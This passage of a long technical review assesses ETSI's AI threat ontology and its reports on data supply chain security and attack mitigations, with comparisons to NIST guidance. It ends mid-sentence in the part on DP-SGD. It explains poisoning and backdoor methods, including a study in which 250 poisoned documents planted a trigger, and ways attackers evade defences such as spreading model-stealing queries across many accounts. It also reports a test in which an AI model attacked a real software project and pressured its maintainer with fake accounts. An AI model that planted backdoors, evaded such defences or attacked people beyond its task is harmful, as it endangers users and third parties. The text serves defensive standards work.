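ETSI's main claim about attackers' use of AI is that it changes the likelihood of an attack but not its impact. ETSI first says cautiously that AI is "unlikely to change the impact of a successful exploitation", but one page later it calls the impact "immutable". The claim covers only the attacker's AI. ETSI accepts that a failure can do more damage when a company adds AI to its own system and comes to depend on it.

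The argument is a good one for a single attack. If thieves copy a customer database, the customers lose the same data whether a person or a program found the way in. The report mentions an energy company that lost $240,000 to fraudsters who used AI to mimic a voice, but a skilled human impressionist could have caused the same loss.

ETSI's own method makes the claim hard to defend for repeated attacks. ETSI raises an attack's impact score according to its intensity, adding nothing for a single attack, 1 for moderate repetition and 2 for heavy repetition, up to a maximum impact of 3. An attack with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 3 has a risk of 3, or major. With heavy repetition, the impact becomes 3 and the risk 9, or critical. The group expected AI to lead to such repetition, writing that attackers would use it to automate, scale and speed up their work. It also expected defenders to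 find it harder to respond in time, and a slow response usually lets the damage grow. ETSI nevertheless repeats the claim in an annex to the method without mentioning intensity.

Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports the claim about likelihood. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a founding member of the AI group, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This is another reason to doubt that AI still counts as bespoke equipment.

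The Government Accountability Office (GAO) appears to disagree with ETSI in saying that AI lets attackers "magnify the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks", though its examples are mainly about likelihood. "Reach" is close to what ETSI calls intensity. The attacker in February used stolen passwords against devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In a case from June, an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products, which makes the code more likely to get through but not obviously more harmful once it has.

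ETSI therefore seems to be right about a single attack on a single asset but wrong about a campaign. The word "immutable" could do some harm if it led analysts to leave the intensity at zero.

### Attacks that nobody directs

In the 2022 report, ETSI generally assumes that a person is using the AI to carry out the attack. It describes AI as acting "in lieu of a (human) threat agent" and says attackers use it for the same reasons as any other organisation, such as efficiency and speed. ETSI notes that if the AI fails, a sufficiently motivated attacker may still carry out the attack manually.

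An incident in July 2026 put this assumption in doubt. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. The test ran with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards, so it is poor evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. It does show that an AI system can attack someone its operators did not want to harm.

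*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has a category for such events, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI of all kinds. In a control incident, an agent compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures through significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. Whether the July incident qualifies depends on how much of the attack the testers' instructions covered. The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before the agent resumes work.

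ETSI's core relation passes this test, because an AI agent can enact a threat against a weakness whether or not anyone told it to. The risk method is harder to apply. ETSI distinguishes a threat source, the person or organisation that wants the breach and benefits from it, from the threat actor who carries it out. In a note, ETSI accepts that an AI system can be both and refers the reader to an annex on AI systems. In the annex's single paragraph, ETSI sensibly advises the analyst to allow for changes in the system's behaviour over time, but gives no way to rate the motivation of an AI source.

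The existing scale for motivation doesn't help much when the attacker is an AI model. At its lower levels, deterrents such as criminal penalties may deter an attacker, but nobody can prosecute a model. The default of "very high" is based on the assumption that the software's only purpose is to attack, but a general-purpose model may attack in the course of some other task.

The roles also overlap, as in the July test, where the model was both part of the institute's own system and a threat agent against someone else's project. An analyst who looked only for threats to the institute's assets would have missed the main danger, which was to that project.

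### The linear equation and the limit to narrow AI

"For illustrative purposes", ETSI also expresses an ontology as an equation:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*X*ₙ + *µ*

*Y* is the domain that the ontology explains, each *X* is a concept, each *β* is the relationship between a concept and the domain, and *µ* is an error term for the unknown concepts. The equation has the form of a linear regression, a statistical method that can estimate, for example, how far a house's size and age explain its price. The quantities in a regression are numbers, and the analyst estimates the coefficients from data. ETSI supplies no data or coefficients, and it doesn't say what units to use to measure a domain such as AI security.

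The equation's form is also a poor match for an ontology. A coefficient has a size and a sign, but it can't distinguish "enacts" from "protects" or show who acts on whom. Terms in a sum also contribute separately, whereas a vulnerability requires both a weakness and a threat that can exploit it, so a product would fit better. The equation establishes only that a domain has many related concepts, some of them unknown, and ETSI could have said this in words.

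The group limited its report to narrow AI, meaning intelligence applied to a single context such as driving or speech recognition. General AI would be able to perform any intellectual task at a human level, but ETSI said no practical example existed. It judged such a development "likely to be decades away at least", in a note that conflates general intelligence with sentience.

ETSI uses a potato to illustrate the difference between narrow and general AI. A narrow system might identify the potato as a tuber related to the tomato, but not as food. If a system could do both, and could also learn about other uses such as printing, that might suggest general AI. Any current chatbot can name the potato's botanical family, give a recipe for poutine and explain how to cut a potato stamp. This is a weak test of general intelligence, but today's models clearly work in more than one context. The agents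 that NIST, NSA and CISA have in mind carry out long tasks with limited human supervision and choose among a range of actions. The group considered only narrow AI, so it left out the systems that now matter most to its account of AI as a threat agent.

### The specification of March 2025

The technical committee that succeeded the group revised the report as *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (ETSI TS 104 050, 2025). As a Technical Specification, it can contain requirements, and it has two. Users must consider AI in the context of each part of the core relation, in both attack and defence, and they must model an AI agent "in adversarial mode" as a specialisation of the threat agent. Neither requirement obliges a company to make its AI safer. ETSI's drafting guide calls for testable requirements. An assessor could check a model for the specialisation, but would struggle to establish whether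 someone had "considered" AI.

The term "specialisation" corrects ETSI's 2022 description of an AI threat agent as an "instance" of a threat agent. In this kind of modelling, an instance is an individual, such as one particular program. AI threat agents are a narrower class of threat agent with members of its own, which makes them a specialisation. They have all the properties of threat agents in general, and the committee adds the capabilities to observe, react and learn. The model still has no way to record who, if anyone, directs them.

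The committee removed the chapter on risk assessment, including its list of four roles. That list now appears in an annex to the TVRA method, which ETSI published a month earlier. In the same annex, ETSI places "do" and "learn" attacks under manipulation in the threat tree but leaves out "reveal" attacks, which seem to fit naturally under interception.

Much else stayed the same, including the linear equation, the forecast of decades and the claim that impact is immutable. ETSI still introduces the threat from AI with a 2019 survey of security managers. Some cross-references use the old numbering, so readers are referred to clause 5 for risk management when that clause now covers the threat landscape.

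The new title refers to definitions, but the specification contains only seven: AI, narrow AI, general AI, superintelligent AI, cognition, predicate and reasoning. ETSI says that the specification defines threats, threat agents and assets, but the list includes none of these, so readers have to look for their meaning in the running text or in other standards. The committee added some useful notes on poisoning, including one that poisoned data may make a system biased even if the original data was not. This account of bias is better than the problem statement's, which treats bias as mostly outside security.

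### NIST's draft taxonomy

In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which also aims to give the field a common language. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so its details may change. It follows an edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) with the same title.

NIST chose a taxonomy, which arranges attacks in a hierarchy by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A hierarchy doesn't by itself show how one attack leads to another, a limitation ETSI saw in its own threat tree. But NIST's draft should be easier to use, because it describes defences as well as attacks, has a glossary, and provides indexes that let other documents refer to individual entries. ETSI's ontology has little to help a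 standards writer cite a particular attack.

The draft is also more up to date, since it concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which have their own index, while ETSI's specification from the previous year still covers only narrow AI. NIST's web page for the draft lists evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse among its keywords. The first three correspond roughly to ETSI's "do", "learn" and "reveal". Abuse, meaning the use of a working model for a harmful purpose, is harder to place because ETSI defines "do" as causing an incorrect output, and a model that writes effective malware on request has produced a correct one.

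ETSI's scheme is also broader because it covers AI as an attacker and as a defence, while NIST concentrates on attacks against AI. NIST's separate guidance on control incidents covers agents that act without instructions. A company assessing an AI agent would probably do best to take its list of possible attacks on the agent from NIST, and to use ETSI's core relation to identify what the agent itself might attack.

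## The report on the data supply chain

An attacker who wants a model to learn the wrong thing usually has to reach its training data first. The people, organisations and systems that collect, process, store and deliver that data make up the data supply chain. The AI group promised a report on this subject at its launch, and ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*, a 23-page Group Report numbered GR SAI 002, in August 2021.

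Security teams normally protect a sensitive system by restricting access to it, but AI developers need continuing access to large amounts of data. Collecting and labelling data is expensive, so many developers get it from other organisations. ETSI points out that this gives attackers more places to tamper with the data.

The report covers only tampering and leaves out data theft, which ETSI calls "a traditional cybersecurity problem", much as the problem statement left out risks that training data shares with any other data. This limit is sensible because a thief who copies a data set leaves the original intact. But ETSI also commits to looking for possible standards on the confidentiality of shared data, and it has little to say about confidentiality because it excludes theft. Theft can also help an attacker with poisoning (tampering that makes the deployed model misbehave), because an attacker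 who has read the data can write false examples that resemble it.

### How training data reaches a model

A company building software to recognise road signs might buy its training images from a reseller. Cameras on vehicles take the photographs, a cloud provider stores them, and a contractor labels them. The reseller adds images from a public collection and sells the whole set to the company. After releasing the software, the company uses photographs from customers' cars in the next round of training.

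Other chains look quite different. ETSI lists sensors, medical devices, documents, trading platforms and log files among the sources. The data may be public, purchased or private, and another model may have generated it. ETSI cites a study by the defence company Northrop Grumman, which found no standard arrangement among British organisations. They commonly stored data in the cloud and did most processing themselves, but some left processing to customers or contractors. The study isn't public, so readers can't check its size or methods.

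ETSI considers data most open to harmful changes during processing, because the people who clean and label it need permission to alter it. A contractor that works for several companies adds to the risk. Customers who store data in the cloud lose some visibility and control, but a large provider's security is usually better than anything they would build themselves.

A company that starts from a pre-trained model also depends on that model's supply chain. In one of ETSI's examples, a compromised language model prepares text for an email filter and causes it to let phishing messages through, which could happen even if the filter's own training data were clean.

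### Four ways to alter the data

ETSI describes three main methods of tampering and adds a fourth from research that was then very recent:

- **Label modification:** the attacker changes the answers attached to the examples, such as marking a stop sign as a speed limit.
- **Data injection:** the attacker adds malicious examples, or adds noise to dilute the useful ones.
- **Data modification:** the attacker changes existing examples, which requires full access to the training data.
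- **Data reordering:** the attacker changes the order in which the training program receives the examples. This can degrade a model because the program adjusts the parameters after each small batch, so the result depends partly on the sequence.

Attackers can inject data most easily while developers are acquiring it. If developers collect text from the web, an attacker may only need to publish a page. Data is easiest to modify during processing.

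ETSI found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had done substantial harm in the real world. It rightly adds that this doesn't prove there had been none, since a competent attack is hard to detect. Its case studies mainly show the effects of bad data, whatever its source. In one experiment, a fairly small number of false records in a medical data set greatly changed the recommended dose of an anticoagulant for more than half of the patients. The closest case to a real supply chain attack involved a website that scans suspicious files. Someone submitted many near-identical files, apparently so that the site would classify them as ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run.

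### Ordinary security, laws and standards

Many of these attacks begin with a stolen password or an unpatched server, so ETSI first recommends ordinary precautions such as staff training against phishing, prompt updates, multi-factor authentication, logging, and giving each person only the access they need. It also recommends that customers write minimum security standards into supplier contracts. These measures keep intruders out, but they do little to stop a labeller with legitimate access from entering false labels.

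The laws that ETSI reviews mostly protect privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the purposes for which a company may use personal data and requires it to keep the data secure, without prescribing how. ETSI found broadly similar laws in the UK, Japan, Russia and California. These laws apply based on what the data contains, not its eventual use, so they don't protect a dataset of road signs that includes no personal data. ETSI also suggests that privacy law could create a new way to attack a model, because a model trained on the full dataset might no longer be valid if enough people exercised their right to have their data erased.

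International standards bodies had begun work on AI. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, for example, had published a report on trustworthiness in 2020. But ETSI found nothing specific to the AI data supply chain. Some UK industries had their own standards for handling data, which ETSI thought could serve as useful checklists elsewhere. The technology was changing too quickly for easy agreement on anything more specialised.

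### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, every organisation returns only its changes to the model's parameters, called updates, and a central server combines them into a new shared model for the next round. ETSI sees this as good for security because the model can learn from more varied data and an attacker controls a smaller part of that data.

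The drawback is that nobody else can inspect an owner's data. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and the server averages their updates. For one parameter, nine honest hospitals each send +1. The tenth sends −9, which cancels the other nine updates and makes the average (9 × 1 − 9) / 10 = 0. The median would still be +1. But using the median relies on most participants being honest, and it may discard useful information when honest hospitals send different updates because they treat different patients. ETSI accepts that the available defences work only in some cases and under certain assumptions.

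An attacker who compromises the central server can alter the shared model directly. The updates can also reveal information about the data used to compute them, which is why ETSI calls the privacy of the basic method "naïve". The technical committee later covered privacy more generally in *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024).

### Hashes, signatures and 100,000 images

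Cryptography offers a more direct check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different value. The supplier signs these values with a private key that only the supplier should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Suppose the reseller of road-sign photographs supplies 100,000 images, each with a label. It calculates a hash for each image and label together:

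*h*ᵢ = *H*(imageᵢ, labelᵢ)

With 32-byte hashes, the list of 100,000 hashes takes up 3.2 megabytes. ETSI suggests a hash tree to make the checks more efficient. The supplier hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains, and signs only the root. To check one image, the buyer needs about 17 other hashes from the tree (2¹⁷ is 131,072, the first power of two above 100,000), or 544 bytes.

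| Event | Result of the buyer's check |
|---|---|
| After signing, an intruder changes one label | Fails, because the root no longer matches |
| After signing, an intruder changes one label and recalculates the root | Fails, because the signature doesn't fit the new root |
| Before signing, a labeller marks 250 stop signs as speed limits | Passes |
| An intruder steals the private key and signs an altered set | Passes |
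| The training program loads the correct images in a harmful order | Passes |

Checking the signature confirms that the buyer has the set the supplier signed, but not that the labels are correct. If each camera signed its photographs, the buyer could detect any later change to the pixels. Signing can't reveal that a labeller chose the wrong label, because there is no earlier, correct version to compare it with. A record of provenance, showing where each item came from and who changed it, would at least let the buyer find the rest of that labeller's work once someone had noticed a wrong label.

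To protect the whole chain, ETSI recommends securing the raw data, the details of preprocessing, the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, the random seeds, the initial and final parameters, and the test results. The seeds can determine the order of the training examples, so a verifier who repeats the training could detect reordering. The list doesn't mention labels, although label modification is the first attack ETSI describes.

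Checking every training step essentially means training the model again. A buyer could save money by repeating only some of the steps, but ETSI warns that a strong attacker would then have a high chance of escaping detection. For example, if an attacker tampers with ten of 10,000 steps and the buyer repeats 500 at random, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. ETSI therefore suggests full verification for high-risk applications.

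### Screening data sets and models

Since a valid signature can cover false data, someone also has to examine the data itself. ETSI describes three ways to find suspicious examples before they affect a model:

- **Outlier sanitisation** removes examples that differ greatly from trusted data. It is fairly simple, but it can remove too much for the model to learn properly, and a patient attacker can gradually shift the boundary of what counts as normal.
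- **Reject on negative impact** removes examples that make the model noticeably less accurate. It is poorly suited to backdoors, because a model with a backdoor can perform normally until the trigger appears.
- **Comparison by source** groups the data by origin and discards everything from a source that looks anomalous. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the poison over several sources, and an honest source may look odd simply because its photographs come from a snowy country.

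ETSI argues that poisoned examples have to lie outside the usual range of inputs to have much effect. If that were always true, screening would be a strong defence.

Other methods are meant to limit the damage if the data or model has already been poisoned. ETSI left most of the detail, including training methods that resist poisoned data, to its mitigation report. The supply chain report does mention frequent retraining, which makes a model less dependent on any one data set but gives attackers more chances to supply bad data.

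### The missing framework and five principles

ETSI concluded that no legal, policy or standards framework specifically covered the security of data supply chains. The finding is plausible, though it rests on a review about two pages long that relies heavily on summaries by lawyers and the trade press. ETSI didn't think the gap was "necessarily a bad thing", because ordinary security practice already dealt with many of the threats, but it saw value in standards or guidance written for AI data.

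It advised against building such standards around particular defences, which were changing quickly and often required expertise in AI. It proposed five more general principles:

- Use hash checks, and match their thoroughness to the risk.
- Where possible, fine-tune or regularly retrain models on data that the organisation has verified itself or has other reasons to trust.
- Follow ordinary good practice in cybersecurity, including least privilege.
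- Keep logs at every stage of processing and deployment.
- Apply existing guidance on supply chains to data and models as to any other component.

Only the advice on retraining is specific to machine learning, and it depends on already having trusted data. ETSI doesn't say how much checking would justify that trust.

### How few documents are enough

In earlier experiments on poisoning language models, researchers generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing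 Institute.

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the standard runs, the amount of training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

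The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 such documents.

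The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

These results don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive the safety training these products normally receive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The behaviours were also simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training set, but that may not be very difficult.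 Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

The study undermines one of ETSI's arguments for federated learning. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, adding other people's clean data may do little to weaken an attack, although the researchers didn't test federated training. Screening could probably find documents full of random tokens, and a filter for harmful content might also catch the poisoned fine-tuning examples, which paired harmful questions containing the trigger with harmful answers. But screening for a negative impact on performance would have little to detect, because the backdoors left the models' normal performance largely intact. Hash checks wouldn't help if the poison was on a web page before the developer collected it, because the developer would sign the poison along with everything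 else.

### The reissue and later guidance

The technical committee reissued the report as TR 104 048 in January 2025. The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow (2025), lists it among the committee's publications. The scope is almost the same as in 2021, but ETSI added an opening sentence saying that the document addresses security problems arising from data supply chains in AI development. The scope still excludes data theft, and the aim is still to identify possible requirements for standards, not to write them.

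Other bodies had begun to fill the gap. In May 2025 the NSA and other security agencies published guidance on AI data that treats the supply chain, poisoned data and data drift as the three main areas of risk. It recommends using digital signatures, storing data securely and tracking its provenance, much as ETSI had. CEN and CENELEC have a technical report on data governance meant for developers, public bodies and auditors, among others, according to iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*. The ETSI committee's own *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has one principle on securing the supply chain and another on documenting data.

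### Eighteen metrics for data quality

In May 2026 a different ETSI committee, TC DATA, published *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), or TR 104 180. TC DATA works on subjects such as data governance and interoperability and, according to ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) DATA*, also contributes to work on the data-related aspects of the EU's AI Act. TR 104 180 mentions collaboration with the AI security committee, but its references don't include GR SAI 002 or TR 104 048.

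ETSI gives a definition, a way of measuring and a worked example for each of 18 metrics:

- **Content:** completeness, reliability, redundancy, accuracy, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, precision, coverage and label quality.
- **Access and history:** timeliness, availability, lineage and traceability.
- **Privacy:** anonymity and confidentiality.
- **Bias:** measurement bias and representation bias.

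Some of these measures overlap. Redundancy and uniqueness both depend on the proportion of duplicate records. Lineage and traceability both measure how much of the data's history is documented, but not whether the documentation is accurate.

The working group tried the metrics on two public data sets. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that sensor readings from aircraft engines did well, but a US census data set raised several concerns. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to identify some individuals, and personal information was in plain text. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, which the group treated as a warning of bias. But that gap may reflect what people actually earned rather than an error in the data.

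The metrics are useful for finding careless mistakes, but they do much less against a deliberate attacker. The integrity score shows why. ETSI quotes a definition under which nobody may modify the data without authorisation, but its formula measures something else:

Integrity = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) / 3 × 100%

In this formula, a value counts as accurate if it falls within the expected range or format. The earlier set of 100,000 road signs, with 250 stop signs labelled as speed limits, therefore scores 100%, because no values are missing, "speed limit" is a permitted label, and no record breaks a consistency rule.

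The label quality metric comes closer to what a buyer needs, because it compares labels with a "gold standard" that experts have checked. If the experts checked all 100,000 images, they would find the 250 false labels, but the score would still look excellent at 99.75%. If they checked 1,000 at random, they would expect to find two or three false labels and would have about an 8% chance of finding none. Those few errors would be easy to mistake for ordinary carelessness, unless someone noticed that they all labelled a stop sign as a speed limit.

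As a Technical Report, TR 104 180 contains no requirements. ETSI recommends turning the report's definitions into a Technical Specification and developing standard test methods. To be more useful for security, the specification would need a separate measure of unauthorised change, such as the proportion of records that still match a signed list of hashes.

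## The mitigation strategy report

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Mitigation Strategy Report* (GR SAI 005, March 2021) collects defences against attacks that put false examples in a training set, alter inputs such as road signs, or copy a model by querying it. Signatures and data screening can keep out some false examples, but they don't stop the other two kinds of attack. The 31-page Group Report concentrates on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and lists 96 references, most of them academic papers.

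The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the original work item, whose goal was "guidelines" for mitigating threats. The published report's scope section instead describes a "technical survey", so readers will learn what researchers have tried but get little help choosing between the options.

### Five attacks and two kinds of defence

ETSI first divides attacks by when they happen. Training attacks (poisoning and backdoors) start while developers are building the model. Inference attacks (evasion, model stealing and data extraction) target the deployed model. ETSI uses "data extraction" to cover both membership inference and model inversion.

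The report then divides the defences by whether they change the model. "Model enhancement" changes the model itself, for example by adjusting its parameters, removing neurons or altering the way it learns. "Model-agnostic" measures leave the model as it is and, for example, check its inputs or limit what it reveals.

| Attack | Model enhancement | Model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (training) | Better data quality; data sanitisation; blocking poison during training | Restoring the correct output |
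| Backdoor (training) | Better data quality; data sanitisation; trigger detection; model restoration | Trigger detection; trigger deactivation; backdoor detection |
| Evasion (inference) | Data preprocessing; model hardening; robustness evaluation | Detecting altered inputs; restoring the input; restoring the output |
| Model stealing (inference) | Managing intellectual property | Query limits; detecting theft; obscuring the output; fingerprinting |
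| Data extraction (inference) | Building privacy into the data; training with privacy | Query limits; obscuring confidence scores |

The distinction between model-enhancement and model-agnostic mitigations has a practical purpose. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model as a sealed product can't retrain it, so it has to rely on model-agnostic mitigations. ETSI writes that if nobody can update a deployed model, "model-enhancement mitigations are the only mitigations possible", but it almost certainly means model-agnostic ones.

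Some entries also seem misplaced. Better data quality is in the left-hand column, but the text on backdoors calls it a model-agnostic method. Robustness evaluation is there too, although ETSI points out that evaluating a model doesn't modify it. The description of a defence is therefore a more reliable guide than its column to whether it requires retraining.

### Poisoning

ETSI sees poisoning mainly as a danger to systems that are retrained often and that attackers have good reason to target, such as spam filters and malware scanners. If a model's inputs are stable and updates are rare, ETSI considers poisoning easy to detect in testing, provided the test data is large and representative. This is compatible with the problem statement, which called poisoned data very hard to detect, because noticing that a model has become less accurate is easier than finding the false examples responsible.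 ETSI also recommends measuring accuracy separately for each class, because overall accuracy can remain high even when accuracy for one class has fallen badly.

**Gradient shaping** is a model enhancement that limits the influence of unusual examples during training. An example's gradient describes how strongly and in which direction it pushes each parameter. Poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients tend to point in different directions. Suppose 99 clean examples each push a parameter by +0.1 and one poisoned example pushes it by −20. The average push is (9.9 − 20) / 100, or about −0.10, so one example has reversed the direction of learning. If the training program caps every push at 1 in either direction, the average becomes (9.9 − 1) / 100, or about +0.09.

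According to ETSI, gradient shaping adds negligible computing time and needs no additional information about the data. But it assumes that poisoned examples stand out. An attacker who knew the limit could spread the same influence over 20 examples, keeping each just within the limit. ETSI calls the published results promising but says the method cannot stop strong, up-to-date attacks.

The only model-agnostic approach ETSI lists against poisoning is to combine several models, such as in a bagging ensemble. The owner trains each model on a different selection of the data and lets them vote. If two of seven models are trained on poisoned data, the other five can outvote them. The owner has to train and run seven models instead of one, and the defence works only if the attacker has not reached most of the data sets. ETSI doubts that this is realistic where the threat is greatest, because the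 owners of those systems struggle to find enough trustworthy data.

### Backdoors

Neural Cleanse is a model enhancement that looks for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct its trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. In a model that recognises road signs, most classes might require changes to around 200 pixels. If a 12-pixel patch is enough to make the model classify any sign as a speed limit, the patch is probably a trigger. The owner then retrains the model on cleaned data so that it unlearns its response to the trigger.

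The method requires the owner to run a search over every class, retrain the model, and have data known to be clean. It also assumes that the real trigger is smaller than the median of the reconstructed ones. ETSI warns that this assumption fails when triggers vary in size, so an attacker could try a larger one.

**STRIP** examines each input as it arrives, without changing the model. It makes several heavily altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. If the photograph is clean, the outputs should vary, because the alterations hide different parts of the sign. If it contains a trigger, the outputs may stay the same, because the trigger determines the output regardless of the rest of the picture.

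STRIP measures this variation by entropy. In a simplified version, if *p*ᵢ is the share of copies that the model assigns to class *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If the model assigns all 20 copies to "speed limit", *H* = 0, which is suspicious. If it divides them equally among five classes, *H* is about 2.3.

STRIP doesn't require access to the parameters, so customers could use it on models they bought. But every input needs many queries to the model, which adds computation and delay. ETSI notes that the underlying assumption "is not universal". For example, a trigger that worked only on certain kinds of photograph might stop working on the altered copies, and the input would then look clean.

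### Evasion and adversarial training

**Adversarial training** is the best-known model enhancement against evasion. Developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs. ETSI explains the method in words. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on testing models against such attacks, credits Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 paper ETSI also cites, with turning it into a minimisation problem with a maximisation inside it. For a set of *n* training examples, the problem is to choose *θ* to minimise

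(1/*n*) Σᵢ max { *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ) : ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε* }

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th training input, such as a photograph, and *y*ᵢ is its correct label.
- *f* is the model and *θ* its parameters.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one.
- *δ*ᵢ is the attacker's change to the input, and ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ is the size of that change.
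- *ε* is the largest change that the attacker may make.
- "max" selects the permitted change that does the most damage, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all *n* examples.

Researchers often measure the size of a change to an image by the largest change to any single colour value. A common limit is 8/255, which means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

The training program can't try every permitted change, so it approximates the worst one. In projected gradient descent (PGD), it changes the image slightly in a direction that increases the loss, moves any colour value that exceeds the limit back to it, and repeats. It then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered image. With ten rounds of changes for each adjustment, training takes roughly eleven times as long. A faster method makes only one change, but ETSI prefers PGD because it is more likely to find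 the worst change within the limit.

ETSI mentions the extra training time, but it also describes such "model hardening" techniques as preserving accuracy. Later evidence contradicts this. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary models of the same or a similar design were on average 7.6 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the comparisons, but the exact matches alone still showed average gaps of 4 to 14 points across the study's four benchmarks.

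The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model of any design. It therefore made about 13 times as many errors when not under attack. Under attack, it still classified 75.3% of images correctly, which is a real but partial benefit.

Adversarial training also assumes that the attacker stays within the limit *ε*. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by more than the usual limit for images allows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier research in which shifting an image's hue and saturation, but not its brightness, reduced some classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, though a person would still recognise the object. ETSI notes that the usual measures of change don't match human perception very well.

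Among the model-agnostic defences, MagNet is designed to clean up the input before it reaches the model. Its detectors reject inputs that differ too much from normal ones. The remaining inputs pass through an autoencoder, a second neural network trained to reproduce normal data. The autoencoder should change a clean image very little but bring a slightly altered one closer to its original form. MagNet adds considerable computing time and works best against an attacker who ignores the defence. ETSI cites research showing that a stronger attack makes it less effective.

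### Model stealing

ETSI recommends encryption and secure hardware to protect against attackers who read a model's parameters directly from a server or device. Most of the defences in the table address attackers who copy a model by querying it and collecting its answers.

ETSI's model enhancement for this case, **watermarking**, helps an owner prove theft afterwards. The owner adds special examples to the training data, such as pictures of teapots labelled "stop sign", and the model memorises them. If the owner later suspects that a rival's product is a copy, they can test it with a few teapot pictures, since an independently trained model is unlikely to label them "stop sign".

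The watermark is technically a backdoor that the owner has planted in their own model, so a thief might be able to remove it with methods for removing backdoors. ETSI cites research on attacks against watermarks. The owner also needs access to the suspected copy, so a thief who uses it only in private may escape notice. ETSI claims that the watermark survives direct copying of the model's parameters, but doesn't claim that it carries over to a new model trained on the original's answers.

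The model-agnostic method **PRADA** tries to detect model stealing during the attack. It analyses the sequence of queries from each user and raises an alarm if their distribution departs from the bell curve typical of ordinary use. The provider has to keep a record of queries but doesn't need to know the model's internals or training data. ETSI reports that PRADA detected all previous attacks of this kind without a false alarm, but that an attacker can get around it by imitating normal queries.

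Attackers can also avoid detection by spreading their queries over many users. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. A limit on each account's queries would have to be very strict to stop such campaigns, and it would inconvenience honest customers. ETSI describes a monitor for detecting users working together, but its designers built it for decision trees, a much simpler kind of model.

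### Data extraction

**DP-SGD** adds random noise to the gradients during training so that no single record has much effect on the finished model. The initials stand for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, which in its simplest form requires that

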